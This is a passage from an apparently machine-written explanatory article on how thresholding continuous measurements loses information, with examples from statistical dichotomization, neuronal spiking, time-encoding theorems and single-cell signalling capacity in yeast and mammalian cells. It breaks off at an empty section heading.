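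The full measurement carries roughly 0.126 bits of information about the symptom score. A median split of the measurement reduces this to 0.078 bits, and splitting the symptom score as well reduces it to 0.050. By the data processing inequality, neither split can increase the information.

These figures assume normal distributions and a straight-line relationship. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, 2006) cites a result that a median split keeps only 48% of the statistical efficiency when the measure follows an exponential distribution, which is skewed. With a curved relationship, the split can lose all the information. If very low and very high body mass index raised disease risk equally, the average risk could be the same on both sides of the median. The high or low label would then carry no information about risk, even if the exact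 index predicted it well.

### How splitting creates effects

Cohen traced the habit of splitting scores to the time before computers, when test designers did it to save calculation. His main criticism was that splitting hides real relationships. Some researchers argued that, because of this, any effect still visible after a split must be strong. MacCallum and colleagues answered that a split can also make an effect look larger. In their simulated samples of 50 people, with a true correlation of 0.1, splitting raised the observed correlation by chance in 41% of samples.

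Splitting two related predictors can create a false effect that more data would not remove. MacCallum and colleagues constructed a data set of 100 people in which a second predictor was related to the outcome only because it was correlated with the first. A regression on the full scores correctly gave the second predictor a coefficient of zero. After they split both predictors at their medians, the second had a statistically significant effect (P = 0.02). Splitting the first predictor had discarded the differences within each of its groups. Within its "high" group, people who were also high on the second predictor tended to have higher scores on the first, so the second label partly replaced the missing information.

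They also tested the claim that splitting makes a crude measure more reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. In a simulated sample of 10,000 people, a median split lowered reliability from 0.80 to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true score.

Royston and colleagues showed how the same problem can change the result of a clinical trial. Doctors had randomly assigned patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a chronic liver disease, to the drug azathioprine or a placebo. By chance, the two groups differed slightly in bilirubin, a blood pigment that strongly predicts death from the disease. Without adjustment for bilirubin, the death rate appeared 17% lower on the drug (P = 0.35, not statistically significant). Adjusting for whether each patient's bilirubin was above or below the median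 changed this to 24% (P = 0.17). Adjusting for the full bilirubin measurement gave about 40% (P ≈ 0.01), because the median split had removed only part of the imbalance. Royston and colleagues called this a rather extreme example, because randomisation usually balances such a factor better.

### Choosing the cut-point that gives the best result

A researcher without an established cut-point may try many and keep the one with the smallest P-value. Each attempt is another opportunity for a chance difference to look significant. Royston and colleagues report that this practice produces false positives 25–50% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. It also exaggerates the difference between the groups. Altman and Royston wrote that the strategy "should never be used".

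If a researcher uses the patients' outcomes to choose the cut-point, each label depends on those outcomes as well as on the measurement. This breaks the Markov chain that the data processing inequality assumes, so the labels can be associated with the outcomes in that sample even if the measurement is unrelated to them. The association will usually shrink or disappear in new patients.

The chosen cut-points are also unstable. In the liver trial, Royston and colleagues found that the "optimal" age for dividing patients was 45 when they considered age alone and 65 when they adjusted for other factors. They then randomly split the patients in half 50 times and found the best cut-point in each half. In 41 of the 50 splits, one half gave a cut-point near 52 and the other gave one near 65, so a patient aged 60 would count as old in one half and young in the other.

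Results are hard to compare when each study chooses its own cut-off. Altman, McShane and colleagues (2012), in *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, cite a review of bladder cancer research in which the cut-off for a positive p53 protein test ranged from 1% to 75%. Using an established threshold, such as a body mass index of 25 for "overweight", avoids the search for a cut-off and the inconsistency between studies, but it still discards the differences within each group.

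### Two nutrition studies

Morera, Dane’el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, analysed two data sets with and without splitting the predictors into high and low groups. In the first, 612 people had taken tests of health literacy, nutrition knowledge and accuracy in reading food labels. Splitting health literacy reduced its correlation with accuracy from 0.30 to 0.14, and splitting nutrition knowledge reduced its correlation from 0.29 to 0.20. Both predictors remained statistically significant after splitting, but together they explained 6% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 17% for the full scores.

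The split also hid a curved relationship, because comparing two groups can show only that one average is higher. In the regression, accuracy rose with health literacy up to a score of about 6 out of 9, levelled off, and then fell among the highest scorers. The peak was near the cut-point, which helps explain why health literacy lost 77% of its explanatory power rather than the 36% expected from a median split of a normally distributed variable. Part of the regression's advantage came from including the curve, since the reported correlations imply that linear terms alone would have explained about 13% of the variance.

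In the second data set, 586 people had their body mass index measured and answered questions about cognitive restraint, the deliberate effort to limit what one eats. A skin scan estimated their fruit and vegetable intake. The conclusions about restraint depended on the analysis:

| Treatment of body mass index and restraint | Effect of restraint | Does the effect depend on body mass index? |
|---|---|---|
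| Both split in two | Significant | No significant evidence (P = 0.062) |
| Index in four categories, restraint split | Not significant | No significant evidence (P = 0.103) |
| Index in six categories, restraint split | Not significant | No significant evidence (P = 0.128) |
| Both kept continuous | Significant | Yes (P = 0.034) |

Splitting restraint and body mass index into high and low groups made it appear that people with more restraint ate more fruit and vegetables whatever their weight. The continuous analysis showed this relationship only below a body mass index of about 30.2.

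The second data set is weaker evidence against splitting than the first. The P-values of 0.062 and 0.034 are similar, although they fall on opposite sides of the conventional limit of 0.05. Splitting body mass index strengthened its correlation with intake from −0.18 to −0.21, a change small enough to be due to chance. The analyses with categories also explained more variance than the continuous one, at 6.5–7.2% compared with 5.9%. The choice of categories can therefore change a study's conclusion, but we can't tell from these data which conclusion is true.

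### When a split is useful

Many clinical decisions have only two options, such as whether to treat a patient. Royston and colleagues accept this but recommend combining the full measurements into a risk score before making the cut. If each risk factor is cut separately, a patient just below the cut-point on three factors receives three "low" labels, yet may be in more danger than someone just above the cut-point on one. In the liver trial, they divided patients into four groups by their final score, and the groups' chances of surviving three years ranged from about 25% to 90%. Processing the measurements before the cut can preserve the information that a decision needs, as in the earlier example where a device rearranged the values of a four-value state before the cut.

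A split can also reflect a real division. MacCallum and colleagues gave the example of cigarettes smoked per day, where many people answer zero. Separating smokers from non-smokers is then reasonable, although it discards the differences among smokers.

Another defence of sorting patients into groups applies when the outcome is rare. Vîrtosu, Crișan and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling*, studied 870 coronary care patients, of whom only 16 acquired an infection in hospital. An old rule of thumb calls for about ten such events for each predictor in a regression, or 40 for the four they considered. With only 16, a few different patients could greatly change the estimated weights. The researchers instead gave each patient one point for each of four conditions: weak pumping by the heart, diabetes, a urinary catheter, and a stay of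 more than five days. No patient with zero points had an infection, and infections became more common as the points increased.

The score is stable mainly because its weights were fixed in advance. In a linear model, a continuous predictor needs one estimated weight, the same as a split predictor, so splitting alone does not solve the problem of having few events. The paper does not compare the score with a continuous one that also had fixed weights. Choosing the thresholds in advance does avoid the false positives that come from searching for the best one.

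### The lithium-response score

Psychiatrists use the Alda score, which runs from 0 to 10, to rate how well a person with bipolar disorder has responded to lithium. Researchers usually count a score of 7 or more as a response. Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda (2020) defended this split in *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation*, using the scores that 59 raters gave to 12 written cases. The raters' scores matched an expert consensus more closely for good responders than for other patients.

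Nunes and colleagues then simulated scores that were accurate at one end of the scale and increasingly erratic towards the other. They reported that a split near the accurate end had more statistical power than a correlation based on the full scores. The full scores had more power when they were equally reliable across the scale.

Splitting can raise a score's correlation with the true response, as a simplified example shows. Suppose half the patients respond to lithium and always score 8, while the others are equally likely to score any whole number from 0 to 6. The correlation between the score and the true response is 0.87, because non-responders' scores vary even though their response is the same. Splitting at 7 removes that variation and raises the correlation to 1. But the full score and the split score each carry 1 bit about the response, since either one identifies every responder.

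The improvement is therefore consistent with the data processing inequality, because the split made the information easier to use without adding any. An ordinary correlation treats a one-point difference the same way everywhere on the scale, even though one end is more reliable. A method that accounted for the unequal reliability could recover the advantage of the split without discarding the original scores.

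The size of the advantage that Nunes and colleagues reported is uncertain. Their published formula for the power of the correlation omits the sample size. For a correlation of 0.4 in 750 simulated cases, it gives a power of 6%, but the correct figure is nearly 100%. If they used the formula as published, they greatly underestimated the power of the continuous analysis.

They also reported that, with enough added noise, the split score carried more mutual information about the consensus rating than the full score. This was possible only because they added artificial ratings to the two versions separately, instead of adding noise to the full scores and then splitting them. The split version pooled many more real ratings in each category, so the artificial ones had less effect on it. Their formulas imply that, at the noise level where the split score overtook the full score, artificial ratings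 made up about a third of the total for a consensus score represented by one case, but only about 6% for each category of the split score.

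## Nerve cells that turn graded voltages into spikes

A high-or-low label gives at most one bit per patient. A nerve cell, or neuron, also turns a graded quantity into a yes-or-no output, but it does so many times a second, and when it fires can vary continuously. Here the target is the input current, the state is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and the readout is the series of electrical pulses, called spikes or action potentials, that the cell sends out.

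Input from sense organs or other neurons moves the membrane voltage up or down by small, graded amounts. The membrane contains sodium channels, protein pores that open more readily as the voltage rises. Open channels let in positively charged sodium ions, which raise the voltage further and open more channels. Other currents limit this feedback unless the voltage crosses a threshold. When it does, the voltage jumps by about 100 millivolts, the sodium channels close, and potassium ions flow out, which brings the voltage back down. The cell then cannot fire again for a short refractory period. An input far above the threshold produces much the same spike as one that barely reaches it.

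### How identical spikes carry graded information

In *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*, Strong, Koberle and colleagues treat the arrival times of spikes as the only carrier of information, since all spikes are alike. In each millisecond, a neuron either fires or stays silent, which conveys at most 1 bit. With 1,000 such windows in a second, the spike train of a cell that fires 57 times a second can have an entropy of up to 315 bits per second, or about 5.5 bits per spike. At a resolution of a tenth of a millisecond, the limit is about 8.9 bits per spike.

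Some of this entropy comes from random variation in timing, which carries no information about the input. Researchers estimate that part by presenting the same input many times and measuring how much the spike times differ. Subtracting it from the total entropy gives the mutual information between input and spikes.

A simplified model called an integrate-and-fire neuron shows how spike timing can represent a graded input. The neuron adds up its input, fires when the total reaches a fixed threshold, and starts again from zero. If the threshold is 1 unit and a constant background current supplies 100 units per second, the neuron fires every 10 milliseconds. Adding 25 units per second shortens the interval to 8 milliseconds, and removing 20 lengthens it to 12.5. Anyone who knows the threshold and the background current can work backward from an 8-millisecond interval to an average added input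 of 1/0.008 − 100 = 25 units per second.

Unlike a one-bit receiver, an integrate-and-fire neuron distinguishes a weak input from a strong one even without noise, because the strong input brings its voltage to the firing threshold sooner.

### A simulated cell with and without sodium channels

In *Consequences of Converting Graded to Action Potentials upon Neural Information Coding*, Sengupta, Laughlin and Niven (2014) simulated a small patch of membrane to measure how much information a cell loses by spiking. The patch had the channel properties of the squid giant axon, and its sodium and potassium channels opened and closed partly at random, as real ones do. A second, otherwise identical version had no sodium channels, so it could not spike. Both versions received the same randomly fluctuating current, with frequencies up to 300 hertz. The researchers varied the current's mean and standard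 deviation and ran 60 one-second trials at each setting.

They also estimated the information in the graded voltage underlying the spikes by cutting each spike out of the recording and bridging the gap with a straight line 6 milliseconds long.

| Signal | Highest information rate (bits per second) | Relative to the graded cell |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage of the cell without sodium channels | 2,240 | 100% |
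| Voltage underlying the spikes | 1,094 | 49% |
| Spike train | 235 | 10% |

All three maximums occurred when the current had a low mean and large fluctuations. The spiking cell then fired about 57 times a second, so each spike carried about 4 bits. When the current had a high mean and small fluctuations, the cell fired at almost the same rate, 58 times a second, but each spike carried only 0.2 bits. Large fluctuations drove the voltage through the threshold quickly, so the spikes came at nearly the same times in every repetition. When the voltage approached the threshold slowly, small random disturbances shifted the spike times much more.

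The tenfold gap between the graded cell and the spike train is partly due to how the information was measured. Sengupta and colleagues used a formula that gives an upper bound on the information in the voltages, but they estimated the entropies of the spikes directly. They also compared all three signals by how well a linear filter could reconstruct the input current from each. The order stayed the same, but the spike train did only marginally worse than the voltage underlying it. This test doesn't settle the size of the gap either, because linear reconstruction can miss information that a better decoder would find.

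### Where the information went

The rates of 2,240 and 1,094 bits per second come from two different cells, not from two stages of one cell. The difference shows that the machinery for making spikes also degrades the graded voltage. Sengupta and colleagues identified three causes of this degradation.

One is the time that each spike takes up, during which the voltage no longer follows the input. The researchers imitated this by inserting 6-millisecond straight lines into the graded cell's recordings. By the linear measure, 10 insertions per second reduced the information rate from 1,148 to 1,090 bits per second, a loss of 5%. With 80 insertions per second it fell to 860, a loss of 25%. (The paper gives 5.3% and 33.5%, because it divides each loss by the amount that remained.)

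Sodium channels also add noise by opening and closing at random, even when the cell does not fire. The effect is greatest near the firing threshold. At an average voltage of −77 millivolts, the cell with sodium channels carried 24% less information than the cell without them. At −70 millivolts, just below the threshold of about −68, it carried 73% less.

The third proposed cause is distortion, because the feedback through sodium channels amplifies some voltage changes more than others. The information that a linear filter could recover fell from 1,027 bits per second at −77 millivolts to 382 at −70. However, the researchers tested two cells in which only one of the two channel types behaved randomly. Both still had sodium channels, but each lost less than 5% of its recoverable information over the same range, so the feedback alone cannot explain the larger fall. Distortion also does not necessarily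 destroy information, because a decoder that accounts for it may be able to undo it.

Random variation in spike timing had little effect. Removing the randomness from either type of channel raised the information rate of the spike train by only about 7%. Much of the remaining difference between the spikes and the underlying voltage probably comes from replacing a continuous signal with a few dozen pulses a second.

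Noise in the input narrows the gap. When the input signal had only twice the power of the noise, the graded cell's best rate fell by 73%, to 595 bits per second. The spike train's rate fell by only about 40%, which would leave it with roughly 140 bits per second. The graded cell's advantage shrank from nearly tenfold to about fourfold because the noise had already obscured much of the detail that spikes discard.

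### Recordings from living cells

The simulated loss is close to one that researchers measured in a spider nerve cell that responds to mechanical strain. *The efficiency of sensory information coding by mechanoreceptor neurons* (1997) reports a capacity of more than 2,000 bits per second for the cell's graded voltage and about 200 for its spikes.

The same experiment gave only about 1,400 bits per second for the electric current that produces the voltage. The researchers measured the current while electronic feedback held the membrane voltage fixed, but they let the voltage vary when they measured it. Because the two measurements describe the cell under different conditions, they are not successive stages of one Markov chain, and the lower figure for the current does not violate the data processing inequality.

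Information rates measured in the spike trains of other animals have been both higher and lower. Strong and colleagues found rates of up to 90 bits per second in a motion-sensitive neuron of the fly, within a factor of two of the limit set by the entropy of its spike train. In *Information transmission at 500 bits/s by action potentials in a mechanosensory neuron*, French and Torkkeli sent up to 500 bits per second through a cockroach neuron, using a code they chose and delivered by mechanical or electrical stimulation. Like the pulses designed for a one-bit radio receiver, this code shows how much a thresholding device can transmit when the signal is adapted to it. The device may transmit less about natural stimuli.

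Some neurons send graded signals and spikes together. In *Spikes in Retinal Bipolar Cells Phase-Lock to Visual Stimuli with Millisecond Precision*, Baden, Esposti and colleagues (2011) found that fish bipolar cells, which relay signals within the retina, use both. Researchers had assumed that bipolar cells were purely graded. The timing of the spikes varied by as little as 2–3 milliseconds between repetitions of a stimulus. Sengupta and colleagues add that the height and width of spikes may carry some information in certain neurons, so measuring only arrival times can underestimate what a cell transmits.

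### When spike times determine the whole input

Under ideal conditions, an encoder that produces only identical pulses loses no information. Lazar and Tóth (2004) proved this in *Perfect recovery and sensitivity analysis of time encoded bandlimited signals* for a circuit that adds up its input and switches its output between two values. The input must be band-limited, meaning it contains no frequencies above W hertz, and the time between successive switches must be no more than the Nyquist interval, 1/(2W) seconds.

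Lazar, Simonyi and Tóth (2005), in *Time Encoding of Bandlimited Signals, an Overview*, give the corresponding result for integrate-and-fire neurons. Let x(t) be the input, b the constant background current and q the quota. If the cell fires at times t₁, t₂, …, and resets instantly after each spike, then the input and background together add up to q between each spike and the next:

∫ x(t) dt + b(tₖ₊₁ − tₖ) = q,

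where the integral runs from tₖ to tₖ₊₁. A decoder knows q, b and the spike times, so it can calculate the exact average of the input over every interval. A band-limited signal cannot change arbitrarily fast between spikes. If the intervals are short enough, only one such signal fits all the averages, and the decoder finds it by solving a set of linear equations.

To guarantee short intervals, the input must never exceed some size c that is smaller than the background b. The combined current is then always at least b − c, and the longest possible interval is q/(b − c). Recovery is exact if

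q/(b − c) < 1/(2W).

In the earlier example, the quota is 1 and the background is 100 units per second, so spikes are never more than 20 milliseconds apart if the input stays between −50 and +50. The spikes then fully determine the input if it contains only frequencies below 25 hertz.

A refractory period makes the condition for recovery stricter. The cell ignores its input during each pause, but a decoder can still fill in the missing stretches because the input's frequencies are limited. *Multichannel time encoding with integrate-and-fire neurons* (Lazar, 2005) extended the proof to cells that gradually leak their charge, as real membranes do. *Self Calibrating Integrate and Fire Time Encoding Machine* (2025) derived conditions for exact recovery from less ideal devices, including ones that respond nonlinearly to large inputs.

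These results are consistent with the infinite loss at a single threshold, because a spike time is continuous and even one can in principle hold infinitely many bits. Because different inputs produce different spike trains, the spikes are sufficient for the input and the data processing inequality holds with equality.

Recovery is only approximate when the timing is imperfect. Lazar and colleagues simulated the switching circuit with an input that ranged between roughly −0.3 and 0.3, and recorded the intervals between switches with limited precision. The typical error in the reconstructed signal was about 0.000014 with 14 bits per interval and 0.0000004 with 20 bits. Each extra bit of timing precision halved the error.

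Logan (1977), in *Information in the Zero Crossings of Bandpass Signals*, had proved the related result that, for some signals, the moments when the waveform changes sign determine the entire waveform except for its overall size, which can never be recovered from signs without dither. This holds if the signal's frequencies span less than an octave, meaning the highest is less than twice the lowest, and the signal meets a technical condition that excludes signals whose shape could be altered without moving a crossing or adding new frequencies.

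The octave matters because a signal spanning more than one octave may have too few zero crossings to specify it. A signal with frequencies between 300 and 500 hertz crosses zero at least 600 times a second on average, and specifying it takes 2 × (500 − 300) = 400 numbers a second. A signal with frequencies between 100 and 500 hertz needs 800 numbers a second but might cross zero only 200 times. Even when the crossings are sufficient, Logan thought recovering the signal from them would be "very difficult and impractical" in general. He distinguished uniqueness, meaning that only one signal fits the data, from the existence of a stable method for finding it.

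### Which conditions real neurons break

The simulated squid membrane fired far too slowly for its input to be recovered exactly. The input contained frequencies up to 300 hertz, so the theorem for integrate-and-fire neurons requires at least one spike every 1.67 milliseconds, or 600 a second. At its fastest, the membrane fired about 86 times a second. Sengupta and colleagues note that spiking neurons can encode a band-limited input without loss if they fire faster than the Nyquist rate, and that their results concern slower firing.

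Several neurons can encode signals together. *Encoding and Decoding Mixed Bandlimited Signals using Spiking Integrate-and-Fire Neurons* (2019) shows that the total number of spikes has to match the number of independent values in the signals. Cells that fire often can make up for cells that fire rarely, within limits. By this count, a 300-hertz signal would require at least 11 cells, each firing 57 times a second, and their spike times would have to provide different information.

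The theorem also requires a background current that always exceeds the largest negative input, so that the cell never goes silent for long. The simulated cell carried the most information under nearly the opposite condition, when its input had a low mean and large fluctuations. That input was negative much of the time, and the cell's spikes could not convey how negative it was. Real neurons also receive inhibitory input that can silence them.

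Noise is a more basic obstacle. Spike timing in the fish retina varies by 2–3 milliseconds, which is longer than the Nyquist interval for a 300-hertz signal. Such variation would matter much less for slow changes in light. A decoder must also know the cell's threshold and background current, both of which can drift in living tissue. The theorems show that turning a signal into identical pulses need not lose information, but they do not imply that real spike trains preserve everything about their input.

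### Why restoring a signal to two values can preserve it

Spiking loses so much information that it must have some compensating advantage, especially as the simulated spiking cell also used almost ten times as much energy as the graded one. (Squid spikes use an unusual amount of energy, so the difference is smaller in many other neurons.) Graded voltages fade as they spread along a nerve fibre, whereas the membrane regenerates a spike at full height along the way. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that spikes may also stop noise from accumulating as signals pass from cell to cell.

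Suppose a message, +1 or −1 with equal probability, passes through a relay with 100 steps, and each step adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. If every relay passes on exactly what it receives, the noise builds up to a standard deviation of 0.25 × √100 = 2.5. A final receiver that reads only the sign is then wrong about 34% of the time.

Suppose each relay instead sends +1 if it receives a positive value and −1 otherwise. The noise at one step flips the sign only if it exceeds four standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about three times in 100,000. After 100 steps, the message is wrong about 0.3% of the time.

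| Number of steps | Errors if relays pass on the value unchanged | Errors if relays restore it to ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 34% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 3% |

Each restoration discards detail. A received value of 0.1 is weak evidence that the message was +1 and a value of 1.2 is strong evidence, but the relay sends +1 in both cases. The restored chain still delivers about 0.97 bits of the original message after 100 steps, compared with about 0.11 bits for the unrestored chain, even when the receiver uses the full final value rather than only its sign.

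The data processing inequality holds at every step of both chains. But it only compares earlier and later points in the same chain, so it does not imply that a chain that discards more information at the start ends up with less. Restoration discards a tiny amount of information at each step, but it prevents noise from accumulating and destroying far more.

Restoration works only if the noise at each step is small compared with the distance to the threshold. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.25, about 2.3% of messages change sign at every step. After 100 steps, the restored message is wrong 49.5% of the time, which is barely better than guessing, compared with 42% if the value is passed on unchanged.

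In a long chain, even small losses at each step add up. If every step keeps 99% of the information it receives, 37% remains after 100 steps and only 0.004% after 1,000. Information can survive indefinitely only if the losses per step shrink towards zero. Restoration makes very small losses possible because the error rate falls steeply as the noise decreases. Halving the noise from 0.25 to 0.125 reduces errors after 100 steps from 0.3% to less than one in a trillion with restoration, but only from 34% to 21% without it.

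Using many relays in parallel can also preserve a graded signal. If 100 relays carry the same value at each step, and each relay in the next group receives their average, independent noise falls by a factor of ten. After 100 steps, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of only 0.25. This requires 100 times as many relays.

Restoration also depends on knowing which values the original could take. If the message could be any number between −1 and +1, the first restoration to ±1 would remove everything except its sign. Passing the number on without restoration would be no better, because the accumulated noise would exceed the entire range. But a sender could convert the number into ten binary digits and relay each one separately, with restoration at every step. All ten digits would arrive correctly about 97% of the time, giving the number to within about a thousandth of the range.

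Neurons restore the height of a spike but not its exact timing. If each of 100 cells in a chain passed on every spike with an independent timing error of 1 millisecond, the final spike times would have an error of about 10 milliseconds. A long chain of neurons could therefore preserve whether a spike occurred while losing the graded information in its timing.

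## Yeast cells that seemed to transmit only one bit

Cells that do not fire spikes also respond to graded signals. A hormone or similar molecule binds to receptors on the cell's surface, a series of reactions carries the signal to the nucleus, and the cell turns genes on or off. The target is the concentration of the molecule outside the cell, and the state is the condition of the signalling proteins inside. The readout is usually the brightness of a fluorescent protein or stain under a microscope. Researchers can set the concentration and record the brightness, but they must infer how much information the signalling proteins carried.

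In 2011, a measurement of this kind gave about one bit per cell, and some researchers concluded that a single cell can detect only whether a signal is present. A later analysis of yeast attributed most of the apparent information loss to stable differences between cells.

### The measurement of one bit

Nobody knows how often most cells in nature encounter each concentration, so researchers report the channel capacity, which is the most mutual information between concentration and response that any mix of concentrations could give. They measure how widely responses vary at each concentration, then use a computer to search for the mix that gives this maximum. Cells in nature probably receive less information, because the concentrations they encounter are unlikely to follow that mix.

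Cheong, Rhee and colleagues (2011), in *Information Transduction Capacity of Noisy Biochemical Signaling Networks*, exposed mouse connective-tissue cells to different concentrations of TNF, a protein that triggers inflammation. Thirty minutes later they measured how much of another protein, NF-κB, had entered each cell's nucleus, where it switches on inflammation genes. From thousands of cells, they calculated that this response could carry at most 0.92 bits of information about the TNF concentration. They concluded that it could distinguish only about two concentrations (2^0.92 ≈ 1.9), and so reliably indicate only whether TNF was present. Several other signalling pathways also gave about one bit, and the highest capacity they found was 1.61 bits, in fruit-fly embryos.

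### How many blurred levels can add up to one bit

A cell with a capacity of one bit may have more than two internal states. Cheong and colleagues found that NF-κB levels followed a roughly normal distribution at every TNF concentration, rather than separating into a low group and a high group. A smoothly graded response can carry exactly one bit if it is noisy enough. When signal and noise are both normally distributed, for example, the capacity is one bit if the signal's variance is three times the noise's.

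Suppose a cell receives one of four equally likely doses. A readout that identifies the dose correctly 81% of the time, and otherwise indicates one of the other three at random, carries one bit. The error-free "low" or "high" signal from the earlier four-value example also carries one bit, but a guess of the exact dose based on it would be right only 50% of the time. Hansen and O'Shea (2015), in *Limits on information transduction through amplitude and frequency regulation of transcription factor*, likewise caution that one bit may correspond to several signal levels distinguished with some error.

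Witteveen, Rosen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in human kidney cells. In *Optimizing information transmission in optogenetic Wnt signaling*, they used light to switch on Wnt, a pathway that guides cell development, for up to 20 hours. When all durations were equally likely, the cells' response carried roughly 0.67 bits of information about the duration. Using only two options, no signal or a long one, raised this to almost one bit. The best mix had three options (no signal, a short pulse and a long signal) and reached 1.12 bits, even though the responses to the three overlapped.

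The average response of many cells also cannot show whether individual cells respond in a graded way. Keshelava, Solis and colleagues (2018), in *High capacity in G protein-coupled receptor signaling*, point out that a smooth average curve could come from cells with graded responses or from cells that each switch on at a different threshold. Researchers have to follow individual cells to tell these apart.

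### What individual yeast cells transmit

*Individual yeast cells signal at different levels but each with good precision* (Andrews and Brent, 2025) reanalyses published recordings of yeast responding to a mating pheromone. The cells carried two added genes. One produced a yellow fluorescent protein in response to pheromone, and the other produced a cyan or red one whether or not pheromone was present. In the main data set, the experimenters had exposed roughly 100 cells to each of five concentrations and photographed them 14 times, 15 minutes apart.

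Andrews and Brent first treated the cells as interchangeable. At a given concentration and time, the standard deviation of the yellow brightness was 47% of the mean, and the capacity was 1.35 bits, close to the earlier results for mammalian cells. But cells that were bright early in the recording usually stayed bright, so most of the variation was between cells. Each cell fluctuated around its own level with a standard deviation of only about 13% of the mean. When they counted only these fluctuations as noise, the capacity rose to 2.66 bits.

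Much of the remaining fluctuation appeared to come from the microscope. Cells photographed at the same position brightened and dimmed together, in both colours. The way the fluctuations grew with brightness also suggested measurement error. When a protein accumulates through many independent random events, the noise should grow with the square root of the total, because the errors partly cancel. Andrews and Brent found this pattern only at low brightness. At higher brightness the fluctuations grew in proportion to the total, as they would if the lamp flickered. They used the square-root pattern to estimate the noise inside the cell, and calculated a capacity of 3.14 bits for an average cell at the end of the recording.

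| Variation included | Capacity (bits) | Equivalent number of perfectly distinct concentrations |
|---|---|---|
| All variation, cells treated as interchangeable | 1.35 | 2.5 |
| Fluctuations within a cell, including measurement error | 2.66 | 6.3 |
| Estimated noise within a cell only | 3.14 | 8.8 |

Each source's contribution to the variation is the square of its relative standard deviation. The total was 0.466², or 0.217. Measurement error was 0.131², or 0.017, which is 8% of the total. Noise in signalling and gene expression added about 0.001, or 1% after rounding up. Stable differences between cells accounted for the other 91%.

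Some of these differences arose because the experimenters had halted the cells at two stages of the division cycle, and cells at the later stage had two copies of each fluorescent gene instead of one. Andrews and Brent attribute about 65% of the biological variation to the stage of the cycle. They could not identify the stage of any particular cell, so they inferred this share from two peaks in the distribution of brightness.

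### How firm the estimate is

An experiment with five concentrations can directly demonstrate at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The higher figures therefore depend on smooth curves that Andrews and Brent fitted to the data, and the 3.14-bit figure also depends on extending the noise pattern from low to high brightness. Their method also counts any random disturbance that lasts for the whole recording as a stable difference between cells. If such slow noise was common, they overestimated the capacity.

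Each cell received only one concentration, so Andrews and Brent had to use the population's average response curve for every cell. This average is less steep than the individual curves because cells differ in sensitivity. They argue that the mismatch does not matter because stretching or shifting the concentration scale does not change the capacity. But capacity can still differ between cells whose responses cover different ranges. They estimated it at 2.73 bits for a cell one standard deviation dimmer than average and 3.38 bits for a cell one standard deviation brighter. The yellow protein is also an artificial addition, so its brightness shows what information reached gene expression but not whether the cell used it in mating.

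Keshelava and colleagues avoided the problem of one dose per cell by giving each human kidney cell seven concentrations of acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, five times each. They recorded the calcium released inside the cell. In a preliminary test with a single concentration, each cell's response was almost the same from one stimulation to the next, though it declined by about 1% each time. Across 433 cells, the average capacity was 2.06 bits, and a more cautious calculation gave 1.65. Individual cells gave graded responses, but over different ranges of concentration. The doses always increased during the 70-minute session, so changes in the cells over time could have affected the result, but the estimate did not require separating stable differences between cells from noise afterwards.

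### Why a readout sets a floor and not a ceiling

In the yeast experiment, the pheromone affects the measured brightness only through the cell. By the data processing inequality, the brightness cannot carry more information about the pheromone than the cell's internal state does. The state therefore carries at least 1.35 bits, the pooled figure, and may carry more. Some information could have been lost in making the fluorescent protein, in photographing it, or because the observer does not know which kind of cell produced the reading.

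The chain rule for mutual information gives the cost of this ignorance. Let K be the stable characteristics of a cell, such as how fast it makes proteins in general. If the experimenter assigns concentrations without regard to K, then K alone carries no information about the concentration X, and

I(X;Z|K) = I(X;Z) + I(X;K|Z).

The left side is the average information in the reading Z for someone who knows the cell's characteristics. The last term is the information those characteristics would add for someone who has only the reading. This term can't be negative, so for a given mix of concentrations, treating different cells as interchangeable can lower the figure but not raise it.

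The loss can occur without any noise. Suppose dim and bright cells are equally common, and four equally likely concentrations give a dim cell a brightness of 1, 2, 3 or 4 and a bright cell 2, 4, 6 or 8. Each cell carries 2 bits about the concentration. But a reading of 2 could come from a dim cell at the second concentration or a bright cell at the first, and a reading of 4 is also ambiguous. Half of all readings are 2 or 4, and each of these leaves one bit of uncertainty. An observer who doesn't know the type of cell therefore gets only 1.5 bits.

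Cheong and colleagues had seen evidence of such differences in individual mouse cells. A fluorescent protein accumulated at a nearly constant rate in each cell, but the rate varied from cell to cell. They also measured another protein, ATF-2, which carried 0.85 bits about TNF. If its noise had been independent of the noise in NF-κB, the two together would have carried about 1.27 bits, but they carried only 1.05. They attributed the shortfall to a bottleneck at the receptors, which they estimated could pass 1.26 bits. Stable differences in the number of receptors would have a similar effect, because they would change both proteins together.

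Averaging the responses of several cells can recover information about the signal they share, because differences between the cells partly cancel out. Cheong and colleagues found that groups of 14 neighbouring cells carried up to 1.8 bits. A tissue can therefore respond more precisely than the single-cell estimate from pooled data suggests, even if no cell's individual characteristics are known.

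A low figure can also reflect a real loss inside cells. Hansen and O'Shea used a drug to control the activity of Msn2, a yeast protein that switches on stress genes, and measured the response of single genes. Two natural genes carried only 1.2–1.3 bits about the strength of Msn2 activity. Even after correcting for differences between cells, Hansen and O'Shea concluded that these genes could reliably convey which kind of stress was present but not how strong it was. In *Information processing in the NF-κB pathway* (2017), Tudelska, Markiewicz and colleagues found that eight TNF concentrations became harder to distinguish as the signal moved along the pathway. Noise at the receptors obscured differences between low concentrations, while later steps saturated at high ones.

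The floor also applies only to states through which all the information passed. *Characterizing the non-monotonic behavior of mutual information* (2023) shows that a protein late in a chain of reactions can carry more information about a signal than an earlier protein measured at the same moment, because the later protein accumulates over time and averages out brief fluctuations in the earlier one. The data processing inequality guarantees only that the later protein carries no more information than the earlier protein's whole history. So the 1.35 bits in the yellow protein are a floor for what the yeast's signalling proteins carried over the whole exposure, but those proteins may have carried less at any one moment.

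### Comparing each cell with its own baseline

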